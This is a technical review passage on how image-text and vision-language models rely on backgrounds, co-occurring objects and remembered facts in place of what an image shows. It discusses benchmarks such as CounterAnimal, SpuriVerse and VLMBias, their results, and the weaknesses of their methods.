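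Both models also assume that captions record the features faithfully, including the details that distinguish one cow from another, but web captions rarely do. Xue and colleagues conclude that captions consisting only of class labels do not improve robustness, and a caption that reads only "polar bear" is close to a class label.

### Features that a model learns but outweighs

Another reply is that models rely on backgrounds but still learn the object. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each classifier on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain grey.

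| How often the background matched the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the classifier trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise the birds once the background was removed. The score for each class was roughly the sum of a bird score and a background score, so a strong background score could outweigh the bird score even when the classifier recognised the bird correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues corrected much of this by retraining only the last layer, which weights the features.

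The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may not have learned what birds look like from Waterbirds alone. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated Shah and colleagues' stacked-image experiment with networks trained from scratch. When the digit on top always matched the class, the networks scored 0% on the worst group, as simplicity bias predicts. But when the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing, a simple classifier could still recover it from the network's internal features with high accuracy. When the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck, however, the classifier could do so only if the digit was misleading in at least a small share of the training images (1% was enough).

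Gradient starvation is therefore rarely total in these experiments. A network can learn a harder feature well enough for someone to recover it, but give it too little weight to affect the answer. In zero-shot classification, the vector of the class description serves as the last layer. If the text encoder has placed "polar bear" close to snow, the image vector may contain plenty of information about the bear, and the model will still choose the wrong name when the snow is missing.

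### How the data and the learning rule share the cause

The Waterbirds results separate the effect of the data fairly well from that of the learning rule, which covers the network's design, its loss and the way training adjusts it. Kirichenko and colleagues changed only the correlation, so the fall in worst-group accuracy comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues gave networks and an optimal classifier the same correlation, so the networks' extra reliance on the background comes from the learning rule.

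The effect of each cause also depends on the other. A preference for large, uniform backgrounds does little harm if the background doesn't help to name the animal, and no learning rule can make up for a corpus without any counterexamples. Most web data lies between these extremes, with a few polar bears on grass and a few other animals on snow. How much a model learns from these exceptions depends on how strongly training responds to them and, in contrastive training, on which other pairs are in the batch.

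## Backgrounds and accompanying objects as shortcuts in image-text models

The photographs of polar bears on snow and on grass come from CounterAnimal, a test set that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. Earlier robustness tests mostly used pictures that were difficult for classifiers trained on ImageNet, and CLIP did well on them. Wang and colleagues suspected that models trained on web data learn different spurious associations, which those tests would miss. They therefore built their test around CLIP's mistakes, which makes some of the results hard to interpret.

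### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear photographs, including those in which the animal was mostly hidden or filled less than half the picture. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand as one of 14 kinds, such as snow, water or tree. They ran a small CLIP model, trained on LAION-400M, on all these photographs and kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they called the photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

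| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy (%) | Hard background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6 | Grass | 70.9 |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6 | Earth | 68.9 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8 | Tree | 41.8 |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7 | Sky | 55.5 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9 | Human hand | 17.0 |

The model's accuracy, averaged over the 45 animals, was 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones. This 30-point gap overstates the effect, because the same model's answers determined the groups, and some backgrounds will have come out best or worst partly by luck. The gap also depended on the wording of the class descriptions, shrinking to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 templates instead of using only "A photo of a {label}".

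Models not used in the selection give a fairer estimate. OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size scored 69.1% on the easy photographs and 45.6% on the hard ones, and it did worse on the hard ones for 43 of the 45 animals. Larger models had smaller gaps. OpenAI's model had one of its smaller gaps on polar bears, recognising every bear on snow and 93.6% of those on grass.

If the models learned these associations from their training data, the easy backgrounds should be more common there. Wang and colleagues checked this with a search tool for LAION-5B, counting backgrounds among the 100 images that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they listed. For example, they counted 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. Arctic foxes were an exception, with 23 on snow and 26 on grass, even though the small model's accuracy on them fell from 67.5%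 on snow to 26.1% on grass. These counts are only rough support, because 100 images per animal is a small sample and a search for the best matches may favour typical settings.

### Whether the selection favoured ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. These lost less accuracy on the hard backgrounds than CLIP models of the same design, which seemed to contradict earlier findings that CLIP is unusually robust. But the test contains only animals and backgrounds that had caused errors in one CLIP model. Nobody had searched for the backgrounds that mislead ImageNet models, so those models would probably do better on such a test even if they relied on backgrounds just as much.

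In reply, Wang and colleagues say they deliberately biased the test towards CLIP to find its spurious associations. They also repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier instead of CLIP. The table gives the percentage-point drop in accuracy for OpenAI's CLIP models and ImageNet classifiers on both versions of the test.

| Network design | CLIP, groups chosen with CLIP | ImageNet, groups chosen with CLIP | CLIP, groups chosen with ImageNet model | ImageNet, groups chosen with ImageNet model |
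|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

With the new groups, the ImageNet classifiers lost more accuracy than the CLIP models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training data contain different spurious features and that their procedure can find either kind. That is a reasonable reading, but the reversal also means CounterAnimal can't show which kind of training produces more robust models in general.

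Every model in the table lost about 10 points or more on both versions, even the one whose groups were chosen with the other kind of model. This could be because web data and ImageNet share some associations, or because some of the photographs are hard for any model. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, and a vulture in a tree has its wings folded, so photographs of each animal differ in pose as well as background.

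### Which part of the picture causes the errors

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these explanations by hiding parts of the picture from the model. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small patches and gives each one a vector. Agarwal and colleagues sort the patches into groups with similar vectors, which might correspond to a bird, the water and the bank. They then prevent the encoder from using one group at a time and measure how far the similarity between the image and a class description falls. If *s* is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without group *k*, the importance of that group is

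$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}.$$

They counted a wrong answer as background-driven if the image regions that mattered most for it lay mainly outside the animal's outline.

On CounterAnimal, a mid-sized CLIP model was wrong on 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the easy errors and 7.3% of the hard errors were background-driven, or about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. Background-driven errors therefore account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. In about 60% of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds.

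Their own measure probably misses much of that reliance, though. Suppose snow raises the score for "polar bear". If a polar bear is on grass instead, "brown bear" might score slightly higher because of the animal's shape. The model would have named the same bear correctly on snow, but the method would count the error as a confusion between similar animals, because snow that isn't in the picture can't be an important region. The error counts also leave out correct answers that depend on the background, such as Agarwal and colleagues' example of a water ouzel that CLIP recognised from the water around it. Such answers raise accuracy on the easy photographs and so widen the gap. The 7% is therefore closer to the share of errors in which the background itself led the model to the wrong name.

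A more direct test keeps the object and changes its surroundings. For their own dataset, COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs of each of 33 ImageNet classes, including vehicles as well as animals. They used an image-editing model to place the object from each photograph in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen, which produced 33,000 images. The same CLIP model's accuracy averaged 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. The drop exceeded 50 points for three classes and was close to zero for three others.

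Each object appears in all 20 settings, so the flamingo problem is less serious here. But the editing model may also have changed the object or left artifacts, and the original photographs were not edited. Some of the 23.8 points may therefore come from the editing. A good control would be to have the same model redraw each object in its usual surroundings.

Agarwal and colleagues altered the edited images further. Making the object smaller reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's mid-sized CLIP model from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors that were background-driven rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy about as much, to 26.1%, but the background-driven share rose only to 16.8%. The model therefore seems to rely on the background mainly when the object is small, rather than whenever a picture is difficult. This fits the finding of Hermann and colleagues that networks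 rely more on whatever takes up more of the image.

### Pointwise mutual information

Researchers can label 14 kinds of background by hand, but not every pair of the thousands of objects that can appear together in photographs, so they need a way to calculate from the captions which pairs are common. Counting the captions that mention both objects isn't enough, because two frequently mentioned objects will often appear together by chance.

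Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *P(a)* is the share of captions that contain word *a*, and *P(a,b)* is the share that contain both words. Suppose that in a million captions, 1,000 contain "butterfly", 20,000 contain "flower" and 400 contain both. If the words were unrelated, 2% of the butterfly captions, or 20, would mention a flower. The actual count of 400 is 20 times as high, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

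PMI is the same in both directions, but how well one object predicts the other can depend on the direction. In this example, 40% of the butterfly captions mention a flower, while only 2% of the flower captions mention a butterfly. A flower is therefore weak evidence for a butterfly, even though it makes a butterfly 20 times as likely.

Qu and Xie calculated PMI for pairs of words in LAION-400M captions, using the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. Their formula divides by the number of different words rather than the number of captions, as is usual, which lowers every score by about 19 but doesn't change the order of the pairs. "Breakfast" and "banana" score −17.9, which means that they occur together roughly three times as often as chance would suggest. "Muffin" and "rifle" score −23.0, which means that they occur together roughly a fiftieth as often as chance would suggest.

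### Objects in unusual company

Qu and Xie then tested whether CLIP is worse at naming an object when it appears with an unusual companion. They chose 200,000 word pairs with PMIs from very low to very high. Each pair joined a word for an ImageNet class with a word for something else that could be drawn. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption containing both words, and the image generator Flux drew the scene. Qu and Xie then tested whether a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the ImageNet object.

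Accuracy rose steadily with PMI (*r* = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation must describe averages over many images with similar PMI, because CLIP names each image either correctly or incorrectly. It shows that the trend is very regular, but the size of the effect is the 14-point gap. CLIP still misnamed many images with common pairs and correctly named many with rare ones.

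Muffins and rifles can each be common in the captions and still have a low PMI together, so using PMI also rules out the simpler explanation that CLIP does badly on rare objects.

A bigger worry is that the image generator, Flux, also learned from images and text, and may be worse at drawing a muffin on a rifle than a banana at breakfast. If the muffin is misshapen, we can't learn much about CLIP from its mistake. Qu and Xie found that the images of unusual pairs looked realistic, but they list this possible weakness in the generator as a limitation. Asking people to name the objects in a sample of both kinds of image could settle whether Flux draws unusual pairs less well.

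Their second experiment largely avoids the problem of badly drawn pairs. They took real photographs from ImageNet and pasted a small picture of another object at a random place in each one. The generator had drawn each pasted object alone on a white background, so it never had to combine the pair or draw the object that CLIP had to name. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75, and the gap between the extremes was 10 points, which badly drawn pairs can't explain.

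In the ICLR 2026 version of *Worse Together*, Qu and Xie describe this as an accuracy drop of up to 10% caused by the edit. But the gap is between images with unusual accompanying objects and images with common ones. Pasting in a common object may have helped CLIP find the right name, in which case the unusual objects lowered accuracy by less than 10 points.

The pasting experiment shows that adding an object to an image changes CLIP's answers, and that the size of the change correlates with the PMI. It doesn't establish that the counts in LAION caused this, because nobody retrained CLIP on a corpus with different counts. Objects that seldom appear near animals, such as machinery, might change the answers for some other reason. To test this, researchers could paste the same object into both pictures of things it often appears with and pictures of things it rarely appears with, and compare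 the results.

### People in LAION-400M

Captions also leave out much of what images show. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, avoided part of this problem by labelling people directly in the images. They downloaded the 375.7 million images that were still online in September 2022 and ran software that detects people. After excluding people who appeared very small, they had about 200 million people in 107.5 million images.

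A classifier then labelled each person's perceived gender as male, female or unclear, with a separate label for boxes containing people of different genders. Girrbach and colleagues had trained it on pictures for which several vision-language models mostly agreed on the label. When two people checked 648 of its labels, they found no case where it had confused a man with a woman. But when a person was mostly hidden, it sometimes based the label on clothing.

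About 42% of the labelled figures were men and 35% were women. Among images where the gender was clear, the share of men was 57% higher for captions with any of 63 crime-related words than for the dataset as a whole. For captions with these words, the share of people the classifier for perceived race or ethnicity labelled Middle Eastern was about three times the baseline, and the share it labelled Black was 51% higher than the baseline. The race and ethnicity labels are less certain, because even the two human checkers agreed only moderately.

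Girrbach and colleagues compared these counts with what CLIP had learned. They used lists of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that occur at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the captions containing it whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. They then measured CLIP's association between the word *c* and gender:

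$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

*F* is a set of images of women and *M* is a set of images of men. The value is positive when the word's vector is closer to the images of women and negative when it is closer to the images of men. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the words on the same scale.

On the larger word list, the counts correlated with the associations of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which images represented men and women. A straight line fitted to the counts accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words. Eleven other CLIP models gave similar results, as did two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers counted how often the people it drew for each word were women.

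This is some of the best evidence that contrastive models take their associations from corpus statistics, because it covers more than 2,000 words and uses counts of what the images show. The 57% to 71% measures how well the counts predict differences between words, not how much of the bias they cause. The remaining variation could come from indirect links, where one word often appears with another that is tied to a gender, or from the training itself. Girrbach and colleagues could not draw conclusions about race, because too few captions combined the listed words with people they labelled as non-white.

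### From the image encoder to the answer

LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, also does worse on CounterAnimal's hard photographs. When Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 choose each animal's name from 20 options, its accuracy was 40.1% on easy photographs and 30.1% on hard ones.

Qu and Xie looked for the effect of PMI in their version of LLaVA, which they built on an encoder trained on LAION-400M. For each question in two standard sets about photographs, they averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in the question and its correct answer. This average had a correlation with accuracy of 0.62 for open-ended questions in the general set and 0.70 for questions about writing in pictures. In both cases, accuracy differed by 15 points between the questions with the lowest and highest average PMI.

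Qu and Xie attribute this to biases in the image encoder, but the language model is an equally plausible source. When the PMI is high, the correct answer is often the one people would expect from the question, so a language model can guess it without the picture. The public LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's encoder, showed almost the same pattern when Qu and Xie used PMIs from LAION. They suggest that the two web collections share the same common and rare pairs. Questions about unusual combinations may also be harder for any model.

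LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI, with a correlation of 0.77 among questions whose correct answer was "yes". Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" for common pairs, whatever the picture shows. The result fits that interpretation, but a model that was better at recognising common pairs would also say "yes" more often when "yes" is correct. Questions whose correct answer is "no" would distinguish the two explanations, because only a bias towards "yes" would produce more wrong answers for common pairs.

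### Objects that are not in the picture

Object hallucination occurs when a generative model reports an object that isn't in the picture. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-HalBench*, tested whether the objects that are present cause such reports. They used an image generator to replace one object in each of 757 COCO photographs with something that rarely appears alongside another object in the scene. In one example, a bear stands on skis, which might lead a model to report a person. After discarding poor results by hand, they had 1,387 edited images.

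They then asked models whether certain objects were in the original and edited pictures. Some questions were about an object that the edit had left in place, and others were about an absent object that often appears with the one they had removed.

| Correct answers (%) | Object left in place, original | Object left in place, edited | Absent object, original | Absent object, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
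| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8 | 79.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 | 85.6 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 78.1 | 80.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 | 86.1 | 72.4 | 79.5 |

All five models became slightly worse at recognising the remaining object. This might be because the object that usually appears with it was gone, but the edit may also have damaged the remaining object, a risk that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. False reports of absent objects are better evidence. Kimi-VL wrongly reported 24.8% of absent objects in the original pictures and 14.6% after the edit. The rest of the scene stayed largely the same, so the removed object had probably prompted many of the false reports. The rate barely changed for the two LLaVA models.

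The false reports may come from the language model even when the encoder has recorded the right information. *NoLan* (2026) reports a test on LLaVA-1.5 in which the CLIP encoder alone could usually detect whether the object was present in pictures where the full model had hallucinated. Similarly, the Waterbirds classifiers studied by Kirichenko and colleagues had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

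Remembering particular training images can also contribute to object hallucination. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) describes a test in which researchers masked objects in images from the models' own training data. The models hallucinated more often on these images than on ones they had not trained on. A model trained on an image and its description may repeat the description even when the object is masked.

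### Errors on ordinary questions

Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse from a model's errors, whereas tests such as CounterAnimal begin with an association that researchers already suspect. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which of these errors might come from a spurious association, and it picked 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In a final test with generated images, the researchers kept the 124 on which a model did much worse when the misleading feature was present.

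The 124 cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. This isn't an estimate of how many of its errors have this cause, because GPT-4o may have overlooked many cases at the first step.

About a third of the cases in SpuriVerse involve objects that usually appear together. For example, a model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing. In a slightly larger group, something prominent distracts from the right answer, such as a person jumping in the middle of the picture when the question is about someone sitting in the corner. Other cases involve things that look alike, such as a mannequin and a person. Distraction and resemblance can cause errors without any association learned from the training data, so SpuriVerse covers a wider range of errors than the spurious associations in CounterAnimal.

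Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original questions, the generated images with the misleading feature, and a random selection of other questions from the same benchmarks.

| Accuracy (%) | Original questions | Generated images | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0 | 24.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
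| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions. GPT-4o was bound to score low because the set contains only questions it had already got wrong. The other models' scores suggest that the same features lead them to the same wrong answers. However, the comparison with other questions exaggerates the effect, because those questions were selected at random rather than from one model's errors. The generated images are a fairer test, and the best models scored about 10 points above chance on them. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems.

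When Yang and colleagues told models to describe any misleading features before answering, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Some of this rise could be luck, since the questions were selected based on GPT-4o's failures with the plain prompt. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose answers didn't affect the selection, also improved, from 37.9% to 51.6%. Asking models only to reason step by step helped GPT-4o less and didn't help Qwen on these questions. The gains from describing misleading features suggest that the models often had enough information to answer correctly but gave it too little weight.

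### Associations that nobody listed in advance

SpuriVerse still requires questions with known answers, which many uses of contrastive models lack. For example, there is no answer key for ranking the results when someone searches a photo collection for "good person". *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding associations in such searches without a list of suspected ones.

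A captioning model first describes every picture in a collection. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption, such as "tie" or "smiling", and software merges those with the same meaning. The model under test then ranks the pictures by how well they match a search term. For each item *e*, the method compares its share of the top-ranked pictures with its share of the whole collection:

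$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

If 30% of all faces in a collection are smiling but 42% of the top-ranked faces are, the difference is 12 percentage points. The method reports differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

The captioning model has biases too, so Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. Suppose the captions mention a smile for 60% of smiling faces and, wrongly, for 10% of the others. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by 0.6 − 0.1, so a true difference of 12 points would appear as 6, with the same sign. The proof assumes that the captioning model makes errors at the same rate in the top-ranked pictures as in the rest. That assumption could fail if the captioning model shares associations with the model under test, for instance by treating the same kinds of face as more cheerful. The researchers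 got similar results with three captioning models, which makes such a failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In one test, Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for the term "good", and the image-text model AIMv2 ranked smiling faces disproportionately high. For "person", it favoured faces captioned as Asian women by 18.7 points and as Asian men by 16.9 points. To check that these preferences came from the models and not from the collection, they repeated the search on a second set of faces. Of the 15 differences they could compare, covering several models, 14 had the same sign in both sets, but some were much smaller in the second. One CLIP model's preference for faces with shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

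Parent and colleagues also tested whether the items their method finds can predict a model's ranking. They trained a classifier to identify the top 5% of pictures from their similarity to 16 of these items. Across four collections, the classifier scored a top picture higher than a randomly chosen picture from the rest about 93% of the time. Because the ranking and the similarities come from the same model, this shows that the items describe the ranking well, but not that they are spurious. In a search for "jewelry", for example, a preference for rings might mean only that rings are typical jewelry, and the researchers leave that judgement to people.

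## Remembered facts against visible parts

When asked how many legs a chicken has in an ordinary photograph, a model can recognise the chicken, recall that chickens have two legs and answer correctly without using any information about the legs in the picture. To find out whether a model uses that information, researchers change one part of a familiar thing, for example by giving a chicken a third leg, and ask for a count. The result is a counterfactual image, one altered in a single respect so that the remembered answer is wrong.

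Answering from memory is a shortcut because it works on nearly every photograph but fails in some cases where counting would succeed. It differs from using snow to identify a polar bear because the remembered fact is true of the animal in general and false only of the picture in question.

### Extra legs and extra stripes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a test called VLMBias and gave it to five models released in the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An image generator drew well-known animals from the side and then added a leg to each. The researchers kept only pictures that clearly showed the extra leg, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The test also includes logos, flags, boards and other subjects, and shows each picture at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

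All five models had learned the usual facts. On 66 unaltered pictures, they correctly answered every question about what the subject was and how many parts it had. On the test itself, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual fact.

| Pictures | What differs from the usual | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, circles or similar elements | 6.1 |
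| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | Half the pictures reverse the well-known answer | 50.9 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |

The overall average weights each row equally, and the illusions raise it. The illusion questions are yes-or-no, and half of the pictures are unaltered, so always giving the well-known answer would score 50%. The other six rows average 11.4%.

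Asking for a yes or no instead of a number didn't help much. When the researchers asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about the altered pictures, the models were right 25.11% of the time. They did little better when told to double-check or to rely only on the image.

Removing the background raised accuracy in the counting test by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the usual answer. But the share of usual answers fell by 40.58 points, almost twice the gain in accuracy, so many answers changed from the usual number to another wrong number. Removing the background may also have made the parts easier to find, so some of the gain may be unrelated to memory.

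Some of the pictures are hard for people too. Human accuracy under a time limit ranged from about 45% to 96%. This is well above the models' accuracy, but the difficulty for people suggests that VLMBias may partly test eyesight.

### Pairs of pictures with small counts

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made the counting easier. Their dataset, first posted in May 2026, has 554 pairs, each consisting of an ordinary generated picture and an edited copy, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Most of the counts are small. People saw each picture for a few seconds and chose among four numbers, and the majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones. (A majority of 25 people can be right even when several of them are wrong, so individuals probably scored lower.)

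Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. On the edited pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number. The usual number therefore made up 77% of the errors, but would have made up about a third if the models had picked at random among three wrong options.

Missing parts misled the models more often than extra ones. The models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, but for only 22% to 36% of pictures with parts added.

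The 49.5% can't be compared directly with the 17.05% on VLMBias. The models and pictures differ, and guessing among four options already scores 25%.

### Usual answers and other errors

PriVE-Bench, a July 2026 test from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), classifies each answer as correct, prior-following (the usual answer, which the picture contradicts) or other. Its altered pictures include changed counts, missing parts, unusual colours, changed fashion logos and brain scans in which the tumour came from a different type of scan. On the altered pictures, GPT-5 (August 2025) was correct 46.7% of the time, followed the prior 51.3% of the time and gave another answer 2.0% of the time. On counting alone, the figures were 15.1%, 84.5% and 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) had almost the same overall split.

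The design makes answers that match the usual fact more likely. The prompts mention that fact before asking about the picture, which the researchers intended as a stress test. The only wrong answer to each yes-or-no question is also the one that matches the usual fact, so hardly any wrong answers can be classed as "other". GPT-5 scored only 78.3% on the unaltered pictures, so some of its errors have causes other than the alteration.

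CounterCount's open-ended questions are better evidence for the split because they offer no answer choices and don't mention the usual fact. On the edited pictures, the 16 models gave the usual number 39.3% of the time and another wrong number 13.9% of the time.

The models' errors concentrate on the usual number of legs, which shows that they answer from expectation. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if models were simply bad at counting, their errors would be spread over many numbers. But a model that couldn't make out the legs would also do best to guess the usual number, so the errors don't show whether models fail to register the extra leg or give it too little weight.

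### Where the usual number comes from

Vo and colleagues attribute the expectation mainly to text. A language model can learn from text that chickens have two legs, and captions seldom state counts, so the expectation more likely comes from other text. As evidence, they report that accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name on the altered pictures, for example "Adidas" on a picture of a four-striped logo.

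Alzahrani and colleagues instead replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, which made almost no difference to accuracy or to the share of usual answers. This shows that the error can occur even when the question doesn't name the animal. It doesn't show, as they infer, that the knowledge must come from the visual side rather than from language alone, because a model could recognise the parrot from the picture and then recall a number it had learned from text.

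Images could teach the same fact. Nearly every photographed chicken has two legs, so a model trained on images and text together could learn to link a chicken's appearance directly to the answer "two".

The patterned grids show that the picture itself can also bias a model's answer. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so there were no facts about them to remember. The number of marks in each cell rises from the edge to the centre, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. Of the models' wrong counts for that cell, 56.02% were the number that the pattern predicted.

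None of these tests traces an error to particular training captions or counts how often the usual number appears in a model's training data. To test whether these errors come from text or images, researchers could train one model on text that states how many legs an invented animal has and another only on pictures of the animal, then show both models a picture of it with a different number of legs.

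### Whether models register the changed part

There is good evidence that weak perception causes some of the errors. On CounterCount's edited pictures, accuracy was 69% when the correct count was two and 20% when it was seven or more. In VLMBias, the models scored 0.44% on car logos, which take up little of the picture, and 17.57% on the larger shoe logos. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which had specific training in counting, averaged 36.02% on VLMBias, about twice the score of the five general models.

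PriVE-Bench supplied crops and magnified views of the relevant region to test whether models fail merely because the changed part is too small. Crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and magnified views raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For the six open models, even the better of the two views usually lowered accuracy, and it added at most half a point. On counting, even the most helpful view reduced average accuracy by 3.1 points.

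Alternatively, models may register the part but not use the information. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, while full models scored 2.12% on the same task. But outsiders can't examine the encoders of the five commercial models, so the two figures must come from different systems. Encoders also retain traces of image processing, and if the classifier could use traces left by the editing, its score would overstate what the encoder records about legs.

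CounterCount provides evidence from attention weights, which determine how much each patch of an image contributes to a model's answer. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly about an edited picture, it gave the edited part 35.2% more attention than when it was wrong. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues then tried four ways to make models use the edited part more, including raising these weights.

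| Change made | Models | Gain in accuracy (points) | Fall in usual answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Warning that images may be altered | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Letting the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Raising attention to the edited part | 14 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Raising attention adds no information to the picture, so the gain suggests that the models were underusing some of the visual information they already had. But the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and edited pictures, and it comes from the best of 12 settings for each model. Better methods might recover more, but for now it's unclear how much of the gap this underuse explains.

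In models that reasoned without tools, accuracy on a subset of VLMBias questions rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40%, then fell. Models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

### When a sentence suggests the wrong word

Fang, Chen and colleagues studied language bias in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (September 2026), looking for the point at which a model's expectations override the picture. They gave models a picture and a sentence with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the picture, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. Without the picture, a model fills in "volleyball". The researchers then asked separate questions to test whether the model had recognized soccer, could connect each game to the right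 people, and could reject the false connections.

They compared cases where a model kept its wrong word after receiving the picture with cases where it corrected the word. The figures below are averages over four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Question, in the beach example | Correct when the model kept the wrong word (%) | Correct when it changed to the right word (%) |
|---|---|---|
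| Is soccer being played? | 81.8 | 91.6 |
| Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball? | 83.6 | 94.3 |
| Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer? | 24.1 | 57.8 |

Even when the models kept "volleyball", they usually agreed that the women were playing soccer. They mostly failed to deny that the women were playing volleyball. A habit of answering "yes", which is correct in the first two rows and wrong in the third, may explain part of this. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for that reason. But a general habit wouldn't explain why the models did so much better in the right-hand column.

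Fang and colleagues measure the strength of the expectation by comparing two probabilities that the model assigns from the sentence alone:

$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\hat w\mid x)}{P(\hat w\mid x)+P(w_{\text{gold}}\mid x)}$$

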